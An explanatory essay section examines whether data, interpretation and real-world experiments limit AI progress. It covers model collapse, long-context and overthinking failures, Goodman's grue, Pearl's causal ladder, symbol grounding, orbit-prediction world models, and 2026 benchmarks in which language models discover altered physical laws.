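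Later work mostly agrees on when collapse happens. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as inevitable if models train exclusively on synthetic data (data produced by AI models), and cites a proof that stability depends on keeping a high enough share of real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of the first claim for the bell curve, but adds that even 1 per cent real data changes the result. The two papers can both be right. In the football example, 1 per cent fresh text stops the rare subjects from dying out, but in the long run only about 40 of the 500 would be present at any one time, compared with 165 for 10 per cent.

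The mathematics applies to models of any size, although larger samples lose rare material more slowly. But in the experiments that end in collapse, researchers discard the human text at each step, which a developer who owns that text has no reason to do. The more realistic worry is that as AI-written pages spread across the web, new crawls will contain a smaller share of human writing, though collections made earlier won't change.

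Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, they do this in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model produces many problems and solutions, and the next model trains on those that pass. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on the unchecked whole, and in some settings better than training on the full set of human-written data.

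Checking a model's output adds new information because each verdict comes from a source other than the model. AlphaZero could learn entirely from its own games because the rules determined who had won. But the result can only be as good as the checker. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that whether checked data improves a model depends on how biased and how selective the checker is. In the football example, a perfect fact-checker would remove false sentences but could not restore a missing subject, and a checker that tended to reject text about unfamiliar subjects would speed up their loss.

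### Long inputs

Adding data to the input can also hurt a trained model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues (2025) gave five models mathematics, question-answering and coding problems padded with varying amounts of other material. Accuracy fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as the inputs grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information. It also fell when the team hid the extra tokens from the models but kept the gap they had occupied, which suggests that length itself does harm.

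Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for tasks that involve looking something up. A language model uses attention to decide how much weight each token of the input gets, and the weights add up to one. If the relevant token has a score s and the others have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, its share is

eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …).

Suppose the relevant token scores 12 and each filler token scores 0. Since e¹² is about 163,000, the relevant token gets 84 per cent of the attention among 32,000 filler tokens. Even with no filler, one other token scoring 12 would reduce its share to about half, and ten would reduce it to 9 per cent.

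Liu placed a statement giving "the secret code of the river" in inputs of different lengths. With neutral filler, a model with 1.5 billion parameters found the code at least 96 per cent of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was statements of the same form, some giving the river a different code, accuracy dropped to between 11 and 21 per cent. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy didn't fall when the neutral filler was visible to the model, but it fell by 46 points when the filler was hidden, as Du and colleagues had done. Hiding the filler apparently creates a gap unlike anything in the model's training, so the method doesn't isolate the effect of length.

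The drop in accuracy with rival codes is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because nothing in the input marked one code as correct. Even a perfect reader who saw two could only guess. When the other statements gave codes only for other things, accuracy stayed at 97 per cent or more in inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, so the contradictory data caused the drop.

Input length still seems to affect reasoning. On MMLU questions, the same small model scored 59.1 per cent without filler and 57.5 per cent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 36.0 per cent with the same length of blank space, which a person would hardly notice.

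Liu's retrieval tests used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the models in Du's study date from 2025 or earlier, so neither result shows how badly long inputs affect the frontier models of late 2026. Developers also have remedies. Du's team asked the model to recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) examines splitting the input among several agents. The Provider Adapter harness for ARC-AGI-3 condenses long histories as it runs.

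### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers adds to its own input, and the extra text can mislead it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks in which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one, they mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits there were. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered correctly nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady.

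DeepSeek's R1 had the largest drop in accuracy. The team sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting puzzles in the prompt, the shortest answers were right about 70 per cent of the time and the longest about 30 per cent. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because an attempt that has already gone wrong may run longer. When the team instead set the amount of reasoning, R1's accuracy on this task barely changed. The result for Opus 4 is more convincing because it appeared both when the team ranked answers by length and when it set the amount of reasoning.

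In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this, so more data helped in this case. Longer reasoning did not worsen results on standard arithmetic tests, and Gema's team had to build special tasks to find the effect.

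Later studies found the same effect on ordinary exams. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after every step and made them answer at once. On the 2025 AIME, the model Qwen3 scored 25.0 per cent with no reasoning and 58.3 per cent with its usual reasoning. On a third of the problems, it reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. Stopping it the first time it had the right answer would have raised its score to 91.7 per cent.

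Only someone with the answer key could stop the model at that moment, so 91.7 per cent is not an achievable score. The figure also includes lucky guesses made along the way, though these are less likely on the AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, than on a multiple-choice test. A practical rule is to stop once the answer has stayed the same for five steps. In tests with images, this halved the length of reasoning but lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 per cent. For a model that can't recognise its best answer, thinking for longer still worked better on average.

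How much reasoning is too much depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) estimates that models start to overthink at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Training can change whether longer reasoning helps. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), models that answer questions about sound got worse or gained nothing from longer reasoning until the researchers rewarded good reasoning steps as well as right answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that length itself does not improve results, and that extra reasoning works best when its results can be judged reliably. Frontier models now gain a great deal from extra reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

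### What selection costs

Larger training runs have produced better models for years, and none of these failures comes close to reversing that trend. Most of the clear cases involve small models, tasks designed to mislead, or training that no developer would choose. Each failure also has at least a partial remedy, so they look much more like engineering faults than signs of a limit on what models can learn from data.

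Each remedy, though, depends on some information about which data or answers are good. A filter needs examples of good text, and a checker needs a criterion for correct answers. Filtering also uses up the stock of text much faster. DataComp-LM kept less than 2 per cent of its tokens, and a developer who is already short of text has to weigh quality against quantity.

Producing and checking synthetic data also takes compute. Transformer cites guesses that this work uses about 20 per cent of the leading companies' compute, on top of the billions of dollars a year they spend on outside data. If compute grows fourfold a year, giving up a fifth of it sets a company back by about two months, which is a modest delay if the data works.

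The supply of expert labour is harder to increase. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, including some that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input. He told Transformer that designing the tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. Recordings of experts at work are usually too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre said that trying to do the work too quickly just produces "slop".

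Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expects the market to overcome such shortages. He also thinks AI will soon learn from far less data, since people already do. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. If Davidson is right, developers will need fewer expert examples, but they will still need to check whether the model has learned the right thing. In mathematics and coding, a program can often do that at almost no cost, and bad data should do less and less harm there as models improve. In fields where only a few experts can judge the answer, adding data faster than they can check it may well make a model worse.

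## Is making sense of data the real bottleneck?

Some critics of the second premise think filters and checkers are needed because of a more general problem. They argue that data alone never determine which patterns matter, what causes what, or what symbols refer to, so a system can take in more data without understanding more.

The argument has three versions of unequal strength, about hypotheses, causes and reference. All three hold that a reasoner has to add something to the data before drawing a conclusion. This is as true of people as of machines, so it can't show by itself that machines will remain less intelligent than people. The dispute is about whether people have to supply what is added, or a machine can learn it with enough data and compute.

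### Which patterns matter?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the second implies that any emerald first examined on or after that date will be blue.

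Bayes' theorem shows why a bigger sample doesn't help. Under either hypothesis, the probability that an emerald examined today is green is 1, so each new emerald leaves the odds between them unchanged. If a jeweller starts out thinking "green" a million times more probable than "grue", the ratio is still a million to one after a billion emeralds. She is right to reject "grue", but she does so because of what she believed before examining any emeralds.

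Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the language. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue if examined before 2050, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". Goodman's own solution was to trust the words that people have already used in many past predictions. If he was right, a machine trained on human text easily avoids the problem, because it picks up the habit of saying "green" from that text.

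David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that if every possible rule linking inputs to outputs is equally likely, all learning methods do equally badly, on average, on inputs they haven't seen. Suppose there are ten inputs, the output for each is 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the outputs for the first nine. Only two rules fit what it has seen, one with a 0 in tenth place and one with a 1. If both are equally likely, any method will be right half the time, even if the first nine outputs were all 1. A method that works must therefore favour some rules over others before it sees any data, a preference called its inductive bias.

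The theorem treats all possible rules as equally likely, and nobody thinks they are. It therefore doesn't prove that a general-purpose learner is impossible, although people sometimes quote it as if it did. Nearly all possible rules are patternless, like nearly all the possible databases in Calude and Longo's theorem, but the world has patterns. The limit on learners also applies to human brains, yet people learn, so at least one inductive bias must suit our world. Evolution gave people theirs, and a machine could get one from its designers or from practice on many different tasks.

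Someone also has to think of the hypotheses. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that machines can't do this. He calls it abduction, the philosopher C. S. Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to an explanation that would make it unsurprising. A man who comes home to a wet kitchen floor thinks of a burst pipe, a leaking roof or a child with a bucket, without going through the endless list of other possibilities. Larson argues that classical programs perform deduction, machine learning performs induction, and nobody knows how to get abduction from either. Bayes' theorem can rank hypotheses only after somebody has supplied them, so it doesn't fill this gap.

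Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg add, in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), that a good theory may contradict most of the data available at the time. Around 1900, a long record of failed and sometimes fatal flying machines gave people good reason to think that humans would not fly soon. The Wright brothers believed otherwise and used their theory to decide which new data to collect, such as the lift of different wing shapes, which they measured in a home-made wind tunnel. Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, whose output would probably have contradicted Galileo, as most of its training text did.

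This is a good argument against a machine that only imitates text, but the example relies on hindsight. Plenty of inventors believed just as firmly in perpetual motion. The Wrights' attempt made sense even if success was unlikely, because the potential reward was large and gliders were fairly cheap to test. A machine that can run tests can weigh cost against potential reward in the same way.

Choosing what to consider is also a problem in everyday action. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) points out that an agent trying to examine every possible consequence before acting would never act. The number of possible combinations grows even faster in language than in chess. By his figures, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 possible 500-word answers. Following the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, he concludes that any intelligence in the real world has to pick out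 what is relevant before it calculates. Evolution gave animals values that do this, so an animal spits out a bitter berry without having to work out whether it is poisonous.

As in chess, this rules out only exhaustive search. The harder question is where a good filter comes from. From the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts rely on a sense of the situation that nobody can write down as rules, so AI programs would never capture it. He was largely right about programs built from rules. Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem because they don't need the rules. They learn from billions of documents what people treat as relevant in a given context, and use attention to pick it out.

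If he is right, machines have learned relevance from data, so it is a poor example of something that data can't supply. But text records only what people have found relevant so far, so it is a worse guide to situations that nobody has written about, which an AI doing original research would often face.

### What causes what?

In *The Book of Why* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. The first, association, is about how likely Y is, given that we observe X. The second, intervention, is about how likely Y is if we make X happen. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether Y would have occurred without X. He argues that data from one level can't answer questions at a higher level without extra assumptions.

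Suppose X is 1 if a person takes a certain vitamin and Y is 1 if she sleeps well. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 people, then:

| | Sleeps well | Sleeps badly |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the vitamin | 40 | 10 |
| Doesn't take it | 10 | 40 |

Perhaps X causes Y, and the vitamin raises the chance of sleeping well from 20 to 80 per cent. Perhaps Y causes X, because rested people remember their vitamins. Or perhaps a regular routine causes both. This would produce the same table if half of all people have such a routine, and X and Y each independently match it 88.7 per cent of the time.

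Giving everyone the vitamin sets X to 1. If X causes Y, 80 per cent of people will then sleep well. If Y causes X, or a routine causes both, the figure stays at 50 per cent. Passive observations can't separate these explanations, because any given observation is equally probable under all three, so even a survey of 20 million people would leave the odds unchanged.

A tiny experiment does much better. Toss a coin for each of 20 people to decide who takes the vitamin. If X causes Y, about 16 of them will sleep well with it or badly without it. Each such result is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely if X causes Y as it is otherwise, and each of the other four is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. Together they change the odds by a factor of

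1.6^16 × 0.4^4 ≈ 47.

Even experiments can't always show whether a treatment made the difference for a particular person. Suppose Ann took the vitamin in a trial and slept well. Would she have slept badly without it? If the vitamin helps 60 per cent of people, while 20 per cent always sleep well and 20 per cent never do, then 80 per cent will sleep well with the vitamin and 20 per cent without it. The chance that Ann needed it is 60/80, or 75 per cent. But if the vitamin helps 80 per cent of people and keeps awake the other 20 per cent, who would otherwise sleep well, then Ann certainly needed it, yet even a larger trial would produce the same two figures.

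Pearl's mathematics is sound, but passive data can still sometimes rule out a causal direction if it includes a third variable. If X and Z are uncorrelated but each is correlated with Y, then Y is probably not the cause of both, because a common cause would normally make them correlated. Methods based on this idea still need assumptions, for example that two effects don't cancel out exactly.

Machines also aren't limited to passive data. A coding agent does an experiment when it changes one line of a program and runs it again. Even a model that only reads has access to other people's experiments, because its training text includes reports of clinical trials. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots" because they may only be repeating causal facts that people have already established. That may well be true of a model that only reads, but most people's medical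 knowledge also consists of facts that others established.

The causal version of the argument shows that a learner that only observes can't get from correlation to cause without further assumptions, however much data and compute it has. People face the same barrier, so the argument gives no reason to think they will keep an advantage over machines that can experiment. But it does mean that a machine's progress may depend on how many experiments it can run.

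### What do words refer to?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad stated the third version in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). In his example, someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, but every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to the world through the senses and defining the others in terms of those.

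Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their story, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages usually follow which. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. It manages small talk until the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate.

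In the same year, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a more empirical case in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*. The AI systems of the time failed in ways that no person would when their input changed slightly, which suggested that they had learned surface patterns without the concepts behind them.

But text contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark examined Llama 2, which Meta had trained only on text, and found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the model's internal activity with a simple linear formula. Training on text had therefore produced a rough map of the world. Such a map still has to be connected to the real world, but a few connections may be enough, just as a traveller with an unlabelled map needs to recognise only a landmark or two. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie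 Pavlick showed GPT-3 what "left" meant in a small grid made of text characters, and found that the largest models could to some extent work out related words such as "right".

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained on form alone, but today's frontier models also train on images and act through software. When Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on the language model GPT-2, its answers were useless, but a current chatbot gives sensible advice. They could reply that the chatbot is only repackaging what people have written about bears. But the octopus had no such text, so the story can't show how much a system could learn from reading most of the internet.

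Whether a chatbot means anything by "bear" is a serious philosophical question, but it matters little for the singularity. A machine that could design better machines would start Good's runaway even if it didn't understand its own words. The reference version of the argument still gives a practical reason to expect uneven progress, with machines doing worse at skills that depend on contact with physical things when few people have described that contact in words.

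### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers draw the opposite lesson from the history of their field. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a lot of data usually beat elaborate models with less. One of their examples was a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of similar photographs. It worked badly with thousands of photographs and extremely well with millions. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than other language tasks because people already produce transcripts and translations for their own purposes, so programs have millions of examples to learn from.

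Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, went further in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He described a pattern repeated in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped at first, but progress stalled and a more general method that could use more computation overtook them. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He advised researchers to build in only methods that can discover the structure of the world, not what people have already discovered about it.

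Sutton can accept that a learner has to add something to the data, but his lesson implies that the addition can be small and general, and that search and learning will find the rest, including which features are relevant. A mild preference for simple rules is enough to reject "grue", and a learner that can intervene in the world can test what causes what. If this is right, the need for interpretation slows machines down only until they have a suitable general method and enough compute.

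The record in games, speech and vision supports Sutton. Language models are a less clear example, because their training text contains a great deal of human judgement about what matters. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that these models imitate people and don't learn from the results of their own actions, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to replace them. Felin and Holweg make much the same criticism but are more pessimistic about machines. Even general methods have an inductive bias, which people have so far mostly chosen. Experiments on planetary orbits show how much that choice can matter.

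### Did a model that predicted orbits find Newton's law?

Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Newton explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

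Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict where each planet would be next in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters, and its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that those force predictions followed. The program found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. All five were wrong, and three left out distance.

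A much cruder method, which predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, led to the correct law in all five samples. But the researchers had made the law easy to find by giving this method the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, whereas the transformer had only their coordinates.

The same team studied models trained on moves from the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The models seem to have kept little more than what is needed to predict the next move.

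Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test is at fault, because fine-tuning changes a model and may destroy the knowledge that researchers are looking for. They left the model unchanged and trained only a linear formula to estimate physical quantities from its internal activity. On systems unlike those in training, the correlation between these estimates and the true values could exceed 0.90, but it could fall to about 0.05 after fine-tuning. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the model discard changing quantities, such as speed and distance from the sun, and rely on constants such as mass.

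This objection is serious, but reading a quantity from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it, as Vafa and colleagues had already noted about such methods. A stronger test is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its output changes, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with a model trained on Othello moves. They found a representation of the board inside the model and altered it to flip a piece. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, showing that it used its internal board. Both Othello results can be right if such models track the parts of the board that affect the next move more accurately than the rest.

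Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. They first noticed that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The model had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it never fully did. Liu's team used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see, and measured how well a linear formula could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity:

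| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Gravitational force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the model fitted an ellipse and continued it, much as Kepler would have done. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse. But over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²,

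where r(t) is now the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the model can get them directly from the positions it sees. It has to work out only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Restricting the input therefore pushes the model towards Newton's account.

This result partly supports both sides. The restriction isn't specific to gravity or planets and applies to much of physics, so it is small and general enough to fit Sutton's lesson. But people who already knew Newton's law chose the restriction. The model that saw 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept that model and its ellipses. The problem was also easier than the original one, because every simulated sun had the same mass and the acceleration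 depended only on position.

Better prediction therefore doesn't always bring a better grasp of the mechanism, so falling loss alone isn't enough to infer understanding. These experiments are weaker evidence about what today's large models can do, since the orbit models could neither choose their data nor reason about it. Vafa's team also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments, along with the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of their answers were poor, and they mostly failed to apply Newton's law, though all three had surely seen it many times in training.

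### Can current systems discover an unfamiliar law?

Two studies from 2026 let language models run their own experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. For *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds with features such as invisible particles, an extra dimension or a force that periodically reverses. They told the models that the laws might differ from ours and asked them to find the laws. In each round, a model chose where to place particles and received noisy measurements of their paths. To pass, it had to predict new paths accurately and explain the law in words.

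| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both did better when they chose their own experiments than when the researchers placed the particles at random, so they had some ability to choose informative data. This is hard to reconcile with Larson's claim. To pass, a model must come up with a law that fits a strange world, and one version of GPT accounted for most of the rise from almost never doing this to doing it about a fifth of the time.

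GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions than Opus 4.7, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds, while Opus 4.7's kept getting better. Wiemann's team suspects that GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it instead of reconsidering the law itself. They also cite a study of AI agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of cases and revised their conclusions after a refutation in only 26 per cent. Most of the worlds on which even the best models failed contained something hidden, such as a third kind of particle.

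These models had been told that there was a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 more recent models no such hint. They put the models in virtual rooms with some balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. In 14 of the 15 rooms, the researchers had altered one physical law. For example, heavier objects fell more slowly in one room, and red balls attracted each other in another. The models could push, throw and hold things, and design their own instruments.

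GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7 per cent). None of the other 11 models did so in any run. In one room, a force drove a red ball north but paused for a while after any push or throw. Astra saw the ball start moving again for no apparent reason, postponed its planned test, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan.

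Astra could also test rival explanations. In another room, a red ball and a blue ball collided, and the red one turned blue and the blue one turned red. Either the balls had exchanged colours or each collision flipped the colour of both. Astra made two red balls collide, since an exchange would leave both red and a flip would turn both blue. They stayed red, which ruled out a flip. Astra had considered two explanations for a surprising fact and devised an experiment to decide between them, which is roughly what Larson thought nobody knew how to program.

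When the researchers raised the limit from 100 turns to 500, Astra still stopped after about 40 and found slightly fewer laws. Better measurement did help, since Astra's success rate fell to 4.8 per cent when it couldn't build instruments. Telling Astra that the laws might be altered, and giving it a clue, raised the rate to 28.6 per cent, so failing to notice that something was worth investigating explains only part of the shortfall. More often Astra found part of a law and stopped. For example, it showed that two red balls attracted each other but didn't find out how the force changed with distance.

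The eleven zeros understate how well the other models did. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7 per cent of its runs too, but the judge, itself an AI model, ruled that none of its reports had enough evidence. Several models had the opposite problem and reported strange laws where there were none. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36 per cent of all reports. One model decided that a grey tile was slippery because a ball rolled further on it, although the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it. No human took the test, so we don't know how well people would do. A person told only to "explore freely" might also stop early.

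The version about hypotheses has therefore lost its strongest claim, that machines can't form explanations, but it still has some force. In late 2026 the best models can find an unfamiliar law, but not reliably, and they do worse when nobody tells them what to look for. This limits what extra data can do for them, because a model learns nothing from an anomaly it ignores. Whether the limit will last is much less clear. Wiemann and colleagues think that reinforcement learning could raise scores on their test, because the models pass many more worlds in five attempts than in one. A simulated world suits this kind of training, since its designer knows the law and can check every answer. But Wiemann and colleagues warn that the skill might not carry over to scientific discovery more broadly, where nobody has the correct answers to check against.

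## Which problems need new observations, not just more thinking?

Outside a simulated world, a new scientific law can be checked only by observation, which may take years. Some critics think this wait limits the growth of knowledge more than a shortage of intelligence does. If they are right, a machine that thinks a million times faster than a biologist will still have to wait as long for a mouse to age.

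### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gives that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing in 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. Nobody knows how cells age, and an AI couldn't work it out from the existing literature, which lacks the necessary data. Getting that data requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. A fast simulation of a cell doesn't avoid the wait, because researchers have to test it against real cells. Kelly says that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

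Kelly expects AI to speed up science, but he argues against the idea of an instant singularity. He quotes a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours and has the parts for nanotechnology two days later. AI has since done much of the protein folding step. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. It needed no new experiments, but it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures biologists had measured over half a century.

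Existing data can hold more than Kelly allows. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Nobody seemed to have connected the two. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. Swanson came up with the idea by reading and thinking, but testing it required a trial. Similarly, theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists detected it at a collider in 2012.

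### Is the environment the bottleneck?

Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI tests, made a broader argument against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. In his summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and the environment currently limits our intelligence more than the brain does. Chollet expected human intelligence to keep growing with civilisation and AI, but only at a linear pace, according to Mind Matters (2018). In a podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but argued that it does not lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

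Chollet had complained that proponents of an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. He added that the civilisation of 2017 would look magical to people in 1517, and that Go programs had recently improved very fast without improving themselves.

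The chimpanzee example is a good reply to Chollet, since no upbringing would teach a chimpanzee calculus. But the comparison between 1517 and 2017 favors Chollet. People had much the same brains in both years, so what would have looked like magic in 1517 came from five centuries of observations, tools and schooling. Go doesn't settle the matter, because its rules are the whole environment and a program can play millions of games in a day.

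In March 2026 Chollet added that intelligence has an upper limit. In remarks quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he described intelligence as a conversion ratio and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. He thinks clever people are not quite at the limit, and that machines will also have more speed and memory.

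A simple experiment shows what such a limit could look like. Suppose one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated, and a test takes a day to show whether a sample contains any of the contaminant. A technician who tests one bottle a day may need 999 days. A better experimenter numbers the bottles in binary, using ten digits, and prepares one mixture for each digit. Each mixture contains a drop from every bottle that has a 1 in that position. She tests all ten mixtures on the same day, and the results give the ten digits of the contaminated bottle's number.

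The better experimenter's intelligence cut the time needed from 999 days to one. But nine tests could never be enough, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 combinations, too few to distinguish all the possibilities, and no amount of thought makes the test itself finish sooner. How much a more intelligent machine would gain in real science depends on whether today's scientists work more like the technician or the better experimenter, which probably varies a great deal between fields.

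### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that we should ask, as an economist might, how much an extra unit of intelligence helps with a given task and what else the task requires. An air force, for example, gains little from extra pilots once it runs out of planes. He listed five limits on how much intelligence can help and suggested ways around some of them.

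| Limit | Amodei's example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed | Replace animal experiments with work on cells in a dish |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between their theories | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity | None in general |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trial system |
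| Physical laws | The speed of light; the minimum energy to erase a bit | None |

Amodei concluded that even very powerful AI would not transform the world in seconds or days. He was still far more optimistic than Kelly, and predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argued that over half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often, because the same few people often make several of them, many don't depend on each other, and some could have come much earlier.

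Amodei's main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial sequences behind it, but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool. Part of that delay was due to missing knowledge. Researchers didn't report until 2005 that the sequences matched DNA from viruses, and an experiment in 2007 showed that they protect bacteria from infection. However, the 2005 result came largely from searching databases, and the later experiments were fairly quick. Better scientists could probably have finished years earlier, so the example supports Amodei, though he chose it with hindsight from the discoveries that worked.

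### How far ahead can anyone predict?

Some limits on knowledge remain even when plenty of data is available. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial error is e and errors double each day, the error after t days is

e × 2^t.

If a forecast's error starts at e and doubles every day, the forecast stays useful for log₂(M/e) days, where M is the error that makes it useless. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds log₂ 1,000 days, or about ten. Adding another ten days requires another thousandfold improvement, or a millionfold in total.

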